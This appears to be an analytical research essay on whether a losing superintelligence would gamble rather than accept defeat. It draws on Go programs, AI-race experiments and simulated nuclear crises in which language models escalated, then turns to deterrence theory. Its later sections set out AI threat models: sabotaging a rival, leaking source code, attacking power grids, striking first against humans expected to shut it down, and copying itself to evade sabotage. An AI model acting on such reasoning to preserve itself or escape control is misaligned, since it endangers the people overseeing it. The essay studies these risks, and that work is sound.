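Go has no dice, so a gamble in Go is a move that works only if the opponent misses the right reply. Suppose a program is about to lose by three points. A solid move gives it a 2% chance of winning by one point, and otherwise it loses by three. A trick gives it a 5% chance of winning by one point, but if the opponent answers correctly, it loses by thirty. A program that maximises its chance of winning plays the trick, although the trick loses by about 28 points on average and the solid move by about 3.

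The narrow defeat corresponds to the settlement and the heavy defeat to the failure outcome. The program assigns both the same value, so it will play any trick with a better chance of winning than the solid move's 2%. People tend to judge a position by the score, so they see the trick as a blunder. When every move has almost no chance of winning, small errors in the program's estimates can also decide which one it plays.

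Programs of this kind also ignore the score when they are ahead. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) notes that they then choose inferior moves and often win by a small margin. *SAI* (2019) reports a test of this on a small board. Two strong amateurs reviewed 20 wins by Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo's successor, and 20 by SAI, which was aiming for high scores, without knowing which program had played which game. They found no inferior moves in 18 of SAI's wins and 11 of Leela Zero's.

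AlphaGo's one loss to Lee is not a clear example of desperate play. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game surprised the program, and experts judged AlphaGo's moves from 79 to 87 to be poor. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes these moves to AlphaGo's search, which had failed to recognise the importance of Lee's move and then didn't look far enough ahead. They may therefore have been mistakes rather than gambles. AlphaGo resigned when it estimated its chance of winning at below 20%. An agent whose only goal was to win would have played on, so the resignation presumably came from a separate rule.

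Designers can include the score in a program's objective, but if the score replaces winning entirely, a small chance of a huge win could outweigh a near-certain win by half a point. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes a version of Leela Zero trained on score alone that was weaker than a comparable program trained to win.

KataGo, another Go program, combines the two aims. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), its utility for a game that ends with a margin of x points is

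(1 for a win or −1 for a loss) + c × f((x − x₀) / b)

Here x₀ is the margin that KataGo currently predicts, b is the width of the board, and c sets how much the score matters. The function f rises from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends, so increasing an already large margin adds little value.

If c is 0.5, the heaviest defeat is at most half a unit worse than the defeat KataGo already expects, while winning is at least two units better. The chance of winning at which a gamble breaks even can therefore rise from zero to at most 20% (0.5 divided by 2.5). This can rule out many tricks with a 5% chance of winning, but not a gamble with a 25% chance.

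KataGo also resets x₀ before each move. If its expected result becomes a thirty-point defeat, it measures further gains and losses from there, much like a person who has got used to a loss. As another remedy, SAI's designers suggested giving the program imaginary bonus points and letting it maximise its chance of winning with them. A program ten points behind could then play to lose by less than ten.

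### People in a simulated AI race

Programmers specify the value of a loss in a Go program, but researchers have to infer how people value losing from the choices they make. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked them to act as rival technology companies.

Each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. A Safe move earned 1 unit of money if the rival also played Safe and 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe. An Unsafe move earned 2.4 units if the rival played Safe and 2 if the rival also played Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth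 £2, and players who tied shared it.

Unsafe moves also created a risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time faced half that risk. But only players who won or tied could suffer the setback.

The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Before the experiment, they predicted that people would play Unsafe less often with a maximum risk of 90% than with 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, compared with 64% when the maximum was 10%. The results about falling behind come from exploratory analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han ran afterwards.

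Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The best predictor of a player's next move was the rival's last one, and people were more likely to play Unsafe after their rival had. Being ahead or behind mattered less. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the log-odds of playing Unsafe by 0.296 (p = 0.048). When the researchers left out the player's first move of the race as a predictor, the drop was 0.238 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113).

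The effect also reversed after a player's own Unsafe move, and this change was statistically significant (+0.466, p = 0.011). The table applies the coefficients to a player who would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe.

| Moves in the last round | Chance of playing Unsafe when one step further behind |
|---|---|
| Both players Safe | 57% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 52% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 46% |
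| Both players Unsafe | 45% |

People chose Unsafe 58% of the time overall, so the lower two rows probably cover more than half of the decisions. In a simpler analysis that estimated one effect of position for all cases, players who were ahead were slightly but not significantly more likely to play Unsafe. The experiment's title therefore overstates the findings.

The rules also apply the risk only to the winner. In a ten-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, each extra Unsafe move gives the eventual winner another 9% chance of losing more than 100 units, an average loss of about 10, but earns only 1.4 units more than a Safe move. A player who finishes behind keeps the extra 1.4 units without facing that risk, so a player with no hope of catching up should still always play Unsafe.

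A failed attempt to catch up leaves the player slightly better off than accepting defeat, so this isn't gambling for resurrection. That also makes the weak effect of position more surprising, because the rules gave players who were well behind a strong reason to play Unsafe every time. They may not have taken into account that the risk no longer applied to them, or they may have predicted that they would catch up.

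Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of the race with four simple strategies. Two always make the same move, and two copy the rival's last move after the first round. The model reproduced the main differences between the three groups even though none of its strategies depends on who is ahead, so copying a reckless rival may explain much of what the groups did.

### Language models in the same race

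Both researchers then worked on a version with language models. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) kept the rules but added races with three to five players. They compared how often two small OpenAI models played Unsafe when ahead, in the middle or last. Some prompts included a *persona*, a sentence describing the company's executive as more or less willing to take risks.

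GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rates were:

| Persona | Ahead or tied for first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Cautious | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Moderate | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| Risk-seeking | 63% | 54% | 50% |

Without a persona, the model took more risks when it was behind, but with a risk-seeking persona it took more when it was ahead. Pham and colleagues suspect that the reversal occurs because unsafe moves are faster. Copies of the model that often play Unsafe therefore tend to get ahead, which raises the rate of unsafe moves among the copies in front.

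The pattern without a persona could be misleading too. If every player has moved safely so far, they are all tied for first and all count as ahead. Cautious races therefore add many Safe moves to the "ahead" column and none to the others. To separate the effect of position from the effect of past play, researchers would have to randomly assign who starts behind.

Position in the race hardly affected how GPT-5.4-nano played. Without a persona, it played Unsafe 84% of the time when ahead and 87% when last. The persona made far more difference. When ahead, the model played Unsafe 3% of the time with a cautious persona and 99% with a risk-seeking one. Across the seven models that Pham and colleagues tested with a full range of personas, moving from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking persona raised the Unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points.

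The larger models also behaved differently from one another. In two-player races, Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. This looks like a response to the level of risk, but the model was playing against a copy of itself that made nearly the same choices, so neither copy would often have fallen far behind. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, the rival's last move was the best predictor of the player's next move.

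It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 37% of questions that required working out the current state of the race and 17% of questions about expected payoffs. A model that makes such errors may not recognize when it is behind.

Qwen's choices also depended on arbitrary labels. In one test, the researchers replaced "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told the model different stories about the race. The story affected its behaviour when P meant Safe, but not when Q did. These failures show that a model can recite the rules of a race and play plausibly without understanding what is happening. They don't show that the seven models the researchers compared with people were confused, because Qwen was not one of them.

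### Nuclear crises with a deadline

The most dramatic evidence that a language model can become reckless when it is losing comes from simulated nuclear crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, including one by each model against a copy of itself.

Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each option a number (−95 for surrender, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war), but the models saw only descriptions. The side that chose the option with the higher number generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

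Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the side holding more territory at a stated deadline of between 12 and 20 turns would win. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 with one, which is between threatening the enemy's cities and issuing a final warning. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one.

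Some of GPT-5.2's explanations closely resemble gambling for resurrection. In a contest for mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn and would have lost everything. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

However, only one of the three models changed much. These are the average levels of all the options each model chose:

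| Model | Without a deadline | With a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 |

With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became about as aggressive as the other two models had been all along. Payne suggests that its training had made it reluctant to escalate, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame that reluctance. If so, desperation removed GPT-5.2's unusual restraint rather than making it unusually willing to take risks.

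The deadlines may not explain the change, because Payne used different stories for the games with and without them. The stories without deadlines were about allies losing confidence or one power overtaking another. In one story with a deadline, an enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and the model was told that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, an enemy was planning to overthrow the government, and the model was told that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. A cleaner test would use the same story with and without a deadline.

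Escalation was also a good strategy under these rules, since choosing the higher option won territory. In an average game, the largest swing in territory was more than six points, and a five-point lead was enough to win. GPT-5.2 won most of the games in which it escalated sharply, so these escalations were not desperate long shots. Under the rules of the minerals contest, the winner would take everything, so a narrow defeat was worth no more than a crushing one, and a purely calculating player would have escalated too.

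Three times a model's move became all-out nuclear war, but only one was a deliberate choice, by Gemini. In the other two cases GPT-5.2 took enormous risks but chose less extreme options, numbered 950 and 725, and a rule that simulated accidents raised them to 1,000, all-out war. The rule could move a choice up by as many as three options, which is the distance from 725 to 1,000. In several footnotes Payne describes all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice, but the main text makes clear that it wasn't.

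Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and the models chose none of them in about 650 choices. The mildest option they chose was a return to the positions held before the crisis. Language models may be bad at accepting defeat, but these models also had little reason to accept it. The prompts warned of terrible consequences for weakness or defeat, a side that conceded would usually lose territory, and no available settlement would have left the loser with something secure. We therefore can't tell from Payne's results whether a losing model would accept a decent offer.

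Threats didn't work well either. The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the other side de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. But the rules penalized restraint, so this is weak evidence about threats in general.

The most worrying of Payne's results may be how badly the other models predicted GPT-5.2's behaviour. In one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. It noted that desperation might overcome its rival's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but still predicted nothing worse than a demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out strike and won. In two other games, Gemini took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that it was bluffing. A rival's past behaviour can be a poor guide to what it will do when it has no turns left to recover.

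### Later tests of models in crises

A much larger test of crisis decisions found smaller effects. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, to recommend actions in situations written by experts on international relations. Each question stood alone, so a model didn't see its position get worse over many turns. For each of the 76 situations about escalation, the researchers also wrote versions with added sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response.

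When the extra sentences mentioned a strategic strike, three models became significantly more likely to recommend threatening or using nuclear weapons. The increase was 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. These increases might not be due to desperation, because the sentences about survival always came with a mention of nuclear strikes.

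This suggests that telling GPT-5.2 its survival is at stake isn't enough to produce the huge change Payne saw. It isn't a direct check on Payne's results, because a state can be in danger without having lost a contest, and the questions had no deadline or territory to win back. Most of the nuclear recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers about escalation.

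Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times. The models gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% they recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's comparison uses at most 14 games per model, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

A model may also choose a nuclear strike when it isn't desperate. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models took over a simulated crisis in its final round. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and launching them would win the game with no possibility of retaliation. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Because a strike carried no risk of defeat, recommending one doesn't show that a model is willing to gamble.

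Greater danger can also make models more cautious. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models in a competitive game generally entered fewer contests and played less aggressively as the risk rose. Claude and DeepSeek became more cautious across the board, GPT-5.4 did so selectively, and Gemini hardly changed. But a danger that a player can avoid by staying out of a contest differs from a defeat that will happen unless the player acts.

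### From these games to a superintelligence

The Go programs give the best reason to think that greater ability would not prevent desperate gambles. Leela Zero was a very strong player and still gave points away, because its objective didn't reward keeping them. Similarly, greater ability would help a superintelligence that valued only outright victory to find gambles with better odds, but wouldn't give it a reason to stop gambling. However, the Go programs' designers specified their objective, and nobody knows whether a future AI would care only about winning. Giving the score even modest weight in the objective changes which gambles a program accepts.

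The experiments with language models are weaker evidence of how a superintelligence would behave, because the models had nothing of their own at stake. GPT-5.2 lost no computing power when its imaginary country lost territory. It may have been predicting what a head of government would do in the story, or trying to win a game. An AI about to lose its own ability to act might be more reckless or more careful. Personas and labels also had large effects, so it is risky to treat any of these escalation rates as a forecast.

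The weak effect of position in the race experiments is not very reassuring either. Players kept what they had earned in each round, even if they suffered a setback or finished last. A trailing superintelligence might keep much less if it accepted defeat, or lose much more if a gamble failed, and none of these experiments varied both amounts.

GPT-5.2's behaviour gives developers a reason to be cautious about their own tests. Someone who had watched only its games without deadlines would have called it the most restrained of the three models and badly misjudged how it acted in games with deadlines. Whether the deadlines or the stories caused the change, its restraint depended on circumstances that a routine safety test might never include. A more capable AI might also recognise that it was being tested, which would make its behaviour in a simulated defeat even harder to interpret.

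## Does expecting to lose make a superintelligence undeterrable?

The argument that nothing can deter a trailing superintelligence has four premises:

1. The agent is sure that it will lose unless it gambles.
2. Defeat is as bad for the agent as a failed gamble, and the front-runner can't threaten it with anything worse.
3. At least one gamble might work.
4. The front-runner can't block that gamble.

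If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows, because the agent's break-even chance is zero, its gamble has a better chance than that, and the front-runner can't change either figure. But small departures from the premises can change the conclusion. An agent that expects nothing from a settlement will still turn down a long shot if failure is slightly worse than defeat, or if it has a slightly better chance of winning by ordinary means.

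Most published work on deterrence in an AI race is about states. Applying it to an AI that acts for itself is an inference, and the inference is weak when the argument depends on things that states have and an AI may lack, such as cities and nuclear weapons.

### Is the agent sure to lose?

Even an agent that sees a settlement as worthless should refuse a gamble that is less likely to work than carrying on, so a race that stays undecided gives it less reason to gamble. Mazarr, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. If so, no single moment will let one side impose its will on the other. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and don't expect a moment of profound disadvantage.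 But he accepts that a clear threshold on the way to superintelligence could change this, and that what each side believes will matter at least as much as the facts.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think such a threshold is likely. If AI systems took over AI research completely, a small lead could become overwhelming, and most projections they have seen put superintelligence months to years after that point. They point out that most leading AI companies plan to automate research this way.

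The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests that certainty about the technology is dangerous. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and each state's chance of winning depends on the gap between them and on how uncertain the technology is. When there is little uncertainty and neither state considers catastrophe very costly, the laggard becomes desperate and the front-runner confident. With moderate uncertainty, both would rather pause in a wider range of situations. The model also has a region called "Subversion", in which the front-runner's pause for safety gives the laggard a small chance to overtake, so the laggard races.

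A superintelligence might forecast better than a government and realise sooner that it was losing. But it would have to predict the discoveries of another superintelligence that might be hiding its work. It may be unable to rule out a recovery until late in the race, when it has fewer gambles left.

### Is defeat really total?

Losing the race to advanced AI would harm a state with nuclear weapons, but the state might survive. Fearon argues in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a state without advanced AI would still be dangerous to invade if it could destroy some of the attacker's cities, either with missiles or with weapons smuggled in beforehand. It could also resist blackmail over its most vital interests.

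In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are more pessimistic. They suggest that AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence good enough to stop a retaliatory strike, and they compare a country with a monopoly on superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. There is no direct evidence on whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, and Rendall and colleagues say that people speculating about it may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

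States about to disappear don't always gamble. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, yet it dissolved in 1991 without a major war. But its citizens and most of its officials could expect to go on living in the countries that replaced it. A defeated AI might have no such future, and it would have no nuclear deterrent unless it seized or built one. How much it kept after losing would depend mainly on its aims and on what the front-runner chose to leave it.

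### What could the front-runner threaten?

Consider an agent with square-root utility and a worthless settlement. Winning is worth 1 to it, and defeat and a failed gamble are both worth 0, so its break-even chance is zero. Now suppose the front-runner can make failure worse than defeat by 0.25, a quarter of the difference between defeat and winning. The break-even chance becomes

0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 20%

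The agent will now refuse a gamble with a 15% chance of success. An agent with linear utility that disliked the punishment just as much would also refuse, because none of these outcomes is a middling share of the prize.

The penalty needed to deter a gamble rises steeply with the gamble's chance of success:

| Gamble's chance of success | Penalty needed (winning is worth 1 more than defeat) |
|---|---|
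| 5% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |

Long shots are therefore the easiest gambles to deter, provided that the front-runner has some way to make failure worse than defeat.

The agent also has to believe the threat. If it thinks there is only a one in five chance that the front-runner will follow through, a penalty of 0.25 counts as 0.05, and the break-even chance falls from 20% to about 5%. The agent must also expect better treatment if it doesn't gamble. If it thinks the front-runner is 50% likely to punish it even after it accepts defeat, perhaps by blaming it for somebody else's sabotage, the break-even chance falls from 20% to 10%.

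Whether an AI can be threatened with something worse than defeat depends on what it wants. If it cares only about continuing to run, and defeat means deletion, the front-runner has nothing worse to threaten it with. If it wants to protect forests, the front-runner could threaten to burn forests that would otherwise be left alone. In general, an AI can be punished beyond defeat if it cares about something that would survive its defeat.

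If the losing AI cared about the welfare of people or other AIs, the most effective threat might be to make them suffer. People should not make such a threat or let their AI make it. The losing AI also wouldn't believe it from a front-runner known to be decent.

Even a morally acceptable punishment may not be credible. The front-runner would carry it out only after the gamble had failed, when punishing the agent would use up resources and prevent nothing. States often retaliate partly to deter future enemies, but a front-runner about to win permanently might not expect to have any.

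The front-runner could try to commit itself in advance to punishing its rival. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and suggest that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. But an automatic punishment could go off by mistake.

### Could a gamble work, and could the front-runner block it?

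Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state could reliably stop a rival's AI programme. Cyberattacks might not be enough, and bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

A superintelligence might have options that governments don't. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who imagines one sending its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain". The AI would in effect recruit other desperate parties to its gamble. Nobody knows how likely such a plan would be to succeed, but even a small chance would be enough to tempt an agent with nothing to lose.

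Defences can deter an agent without making success impossible, as long as the agent has something to keep. Suppose that defences reduce the best available gamble's chance of success from 20% to 8%:

| Agent's situation | Break-even chance | 20% chance of success | 8% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement worth 1% of the prize, square-root utility | 10% | Gambles | Accepts defeat |
| Settlement worth 1% of the prize, linear utility | 1% | Gambles | Gambles |
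| Worthless settlement, no added punishment | 0% | Gambles | Gambles |
| Worthless settlement, failure 0.1 worse than defeat | 9% | Gambles | Accepts defeat |

The same defences deter the square-root agent but not the linear one, which values an 8% chance of everything more than its 1%. In the third row, only complete denial works, because the agent will take any chance above zero. The last row shows that a punishment too weak to deter a gamble with a 20% chance of success can deter it once defences have lowered the odds.

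Complete denial is probably unrealistic against a superintelligence, which could look for weaknesses the front-runner had missed. It could also try several schemes. If each of ten schemes has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 9.6%. With eleven, it is about 10.5%, enough to tempt the square-root agent in the first row.

Blocking some gambles may also push the agent towards more destructive ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make this point about states in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, a rival that wanted to stop them could threaten only missile strikes. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour deterrence through sabotage should not want the strongest possible cybersecurity. Similarly, an AI that was prevented from stealing a few chips might try to bring down the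 electricity grid instead.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller propose making American AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. They aim to get through the transition to advanced AI without disaster, whoever is ahead. Resilience can discourage an attack by reducing what the attacker would achieve, but only if the attacker knows about it. A secret defence may still stop a gamble once it starts.

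### Gambling before defeat is certain

An agent that waits until it is sure to lose may have no good gambles left. Earlier we considered a trailing agent with a 20% chance of catching up and a sabotage plan whose chance of success would fall from 15% today to 5% next month. It preferred to wait, because waiting gave it a 24% chance of winning overall.

Now suppose the agent fears that the front-runner will strike within the month and remove both options. If it thinks this is 50% likely, waiting gives it only a 12% chance of winning, so it should try sabotage today. The fear of attack makes it gamble while it still has a one in five chance of winning by ordinary means. In this example, it gambles immediately if it thinks a strike is more than 37.5% likely.

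The front-runner can make the same calculation. If it expects its rival to gamble today with a 15% chance of success, it may decide to strike first, even if that means losing 10% of everything it has. The front-runner's preparations would then increase the rival's fear. Rendall and colleagues describe the same problem between people and an AI that hasn't yet become superintelligent. People might fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI might expect them to shut it down. Both might have reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

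Timing matters for states too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has to attack before the superintelligence exists. They think a rival might risk a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping to avoid all-out war. A rival that thought it could win the race would have less reason to strike.

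The front-runner may be more likely to attack than the laggard. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which states might start a preventive war. They judged war unlikely overall, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. If this is also true of AI agents, trying to deter a desperate laggard addresses only part of the danger. A front-runner that promised not to attack could remove one reason for its rival to gamble early, if the rival believed the promise.

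Past rivals have often considered preventive attacks without carrying them out. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Both countries built their arsenals without such an attack. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack in time.

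### Forecasts, secrecy and bluffing

Better forecasting could make an agent gamble earlier, because it would foresee defeat while its odds were still good. It could also prevent a fight, because rivals that agree about who would win have less reason to fight, and an agent that can see its plan will fail has no reason to try it. So better forecasting is most dangerous when the agent can tell that it is losing but not whether a gamble would work.

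If leaders' beliefs drive the decision to attack, telling them how powerful AI might become could make them more likely to attack. But leaders who are kept uninformed would be badly prepared if the technology turned out to be as powerful as its developers expect. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, draws this dilemma from RAND's work on preventive attack.

A front-runner that hides its lead may keep its rival from despairing, or the rival may imagine that the lead is even larger. Rendall and colleagues warn that after secret cyberattacks, one side could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. Both sides might then fight, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

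A trailing agent might also pretend to be desperate. If the front-runner makes concessions to desperate rivals so that they won't gamble, an agent with a good settlement has a reason to claim that it has nothing to lose. The front-runner may therefore ignore such claims, even when they are true. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them, so the United States might wrongly assume that China's next threat is a bluff. He suggests that China could show it is serious by starting with small attacks and gradually escalating.

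That would be harder for an AI whose gamble depended on surprise, because a small attack would alert the front-runner and might ruin its only plan. A truly desperate AI might therefore give no warning, and most of the warnings the front-runner received could be bluffs.

### The case that catastrophe deters nobody

The strongest formal case against deterrence comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states compete to deploy an advanced AI system first. The system is worth V to the winner if it is safe, which has probability π. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. Deploying it costs I. If the winner takes everything, the first to deploy expects

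πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the other expects

−(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both expressions, so it cancels out when a state compares them. All that matters is whether πV is greater than I. Suppose the system is worth 80, has a 50% chance of being safe and costs 10 to deploy:

| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy | Advantage of deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
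| 100 | −20 | −50 | 30 |
| 1,000 | −470 | −500 | 30 |

Both states would be better off if neither deployed the system, but each would rather deploy first than let the other go first, even if the catastrophe were ten times worse.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". The Lowy Institute article applies the same term to the position of Washington and Beijing. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, Tan's region covers prizes worth between 20 and 120. If the loss is 1,000, it extends from 20 to 1,020. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that holds back can expect to stay safe, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason not to attack.

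Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that states will accept enormous risks to avoid losing. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a 10% or higher risk of losing control of AI. By comparison, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept only a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

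Tan's result depends on the rival being certain to deploy. The model describes a race that is already under way, and Tan contrasts it with an earlier model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a sufficiently high risk of catastrophe can make cooperation stable. If a state thought its rival might hold back too, in which case nobody would deploy, it would expect to lose less by waiting. Using the table's figures, if a catastrophe means a loss of 100, the state should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do so. If the loss is 1,000, that threshold rises to 94%. So a worse catastrophe does deter a state that has a reasonable hope that its rival will hold back.

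The calculation also assumes that both states' systems are equally safe. Tan shows that a state has an extra reason to race if it thinks its own system is safer, and the same formula implies that a state with a less safe system has a reason to hold back. Suppose a laggard's rushed system has a 30% chance of being safe and the front-runner's has a 50% chance. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, deploying first leaves the laggard 6 worse off than letting the front-runner deploy. If a catastrophe counted as no loss, deploying first would leave it 14 better off. A trailing agent with an untested successor would probably be in a similar position, so the risk of catastrophe might deter it.

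But this works only if the agent cares about what the catastrophe would destroy. None of these figures would deter an AI that was indifferent to harm to others and expected nothing from defeat. An AI that preferred the front-runner's victory to a runaway successor would have a reason to hold back even without a threat.

Tan also finds that a penalty can restore restraint if it falls only on the state that deploys. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 100, an additional penalty of 100 on that state would raise the smallest prize worth racing for from 20 to 120. Tan suggests making developers deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, but acknowledges that no developer could afford a deposit large enough to match the damage from a global catastrophe. A developer facing total defeat might also decide that winning was worth losing the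 deposit.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think deterrence can work, but they focus on deterring the front-runner. Under their proposal, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate the others with superintelligence should expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeds. They argue that the major powers are already in this situation and that governments should make it more stable.

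The trailing state's desperation helps deterrence here because it makes the threat of sabotage easier to believe. If the threat works, neither side gets far enough ahead for the other to be sure of losing, so the first premise of the argument against deterrence no longer holds.

The proposed responses start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data. A state could then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the front-runner could not block all of this. No current defence can protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage it.

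Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues, including Mazarr, have raised an objection that closely resembles gambling for resurrection. A state that halts its AI project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would lose if the sabotage went ahead. If halting, its settlement, is as bad as sabotage, its failure outcome, the state may as well keep going and hope the project survives.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would be useful even against a state determined to continue. The state would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down. Rivals could also reserve their most severe threats for especially dangerous methods, such as fully automated AI research, to push the state towards safer ones. If it ignored milder attacks, rivals would know that it was hostile and could consider stronger measures.

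Even if this reply is right, the objection partly holds, because slowing the project is denial, which works whether or not the state fears sabotage. To deter a state that expects to lose its project either way, rivals need to let it keep a safer project or threaten something else it values.

Mazarr also thinks the threats would be dangerous. Neither side could reliably tell how close its rival was to superintelligence, so each would watch the other constantly and might start a war by mistake. And if one side reached superintelligence before the other struck, it might be able to block the attack. He proposes instead that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while making those projects hard to destroy and keeping the ability to retaliate. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could get away with striking first, whereas MAIM depends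 on both sides being ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race would create most of these dangers with or without MAIM. They recommend inspections, regular talks and agreed escalation steps to reduce mistakes. They also argue that a threat can deter without an exact red line. American generals have suggested the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. But Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

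Delaney estimates a 25% chance that MAIM will delay American superintelligence by at least six months. He gets this by combining his estimates of China's fears and its willingness to attack with a 60% chance that the United States then backs down. These are personal estimates. He treats the three steps as largely independent, but the United States might be less likely to back down if it had spent years hardening its data centres against attack.

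Two superintelligences might threaten to sabotage each other in the same way, but nobody has shown that this would be stable. The threats would deter only while each remained vulnerable to the other. A front-runner that had spread copies of itself across thousands of sites might no longer fear sabotage, and a trailing agent that expected this would have a reason to attack before the copying was complete.

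## Can the front-runner make accepting defeat the better choice?

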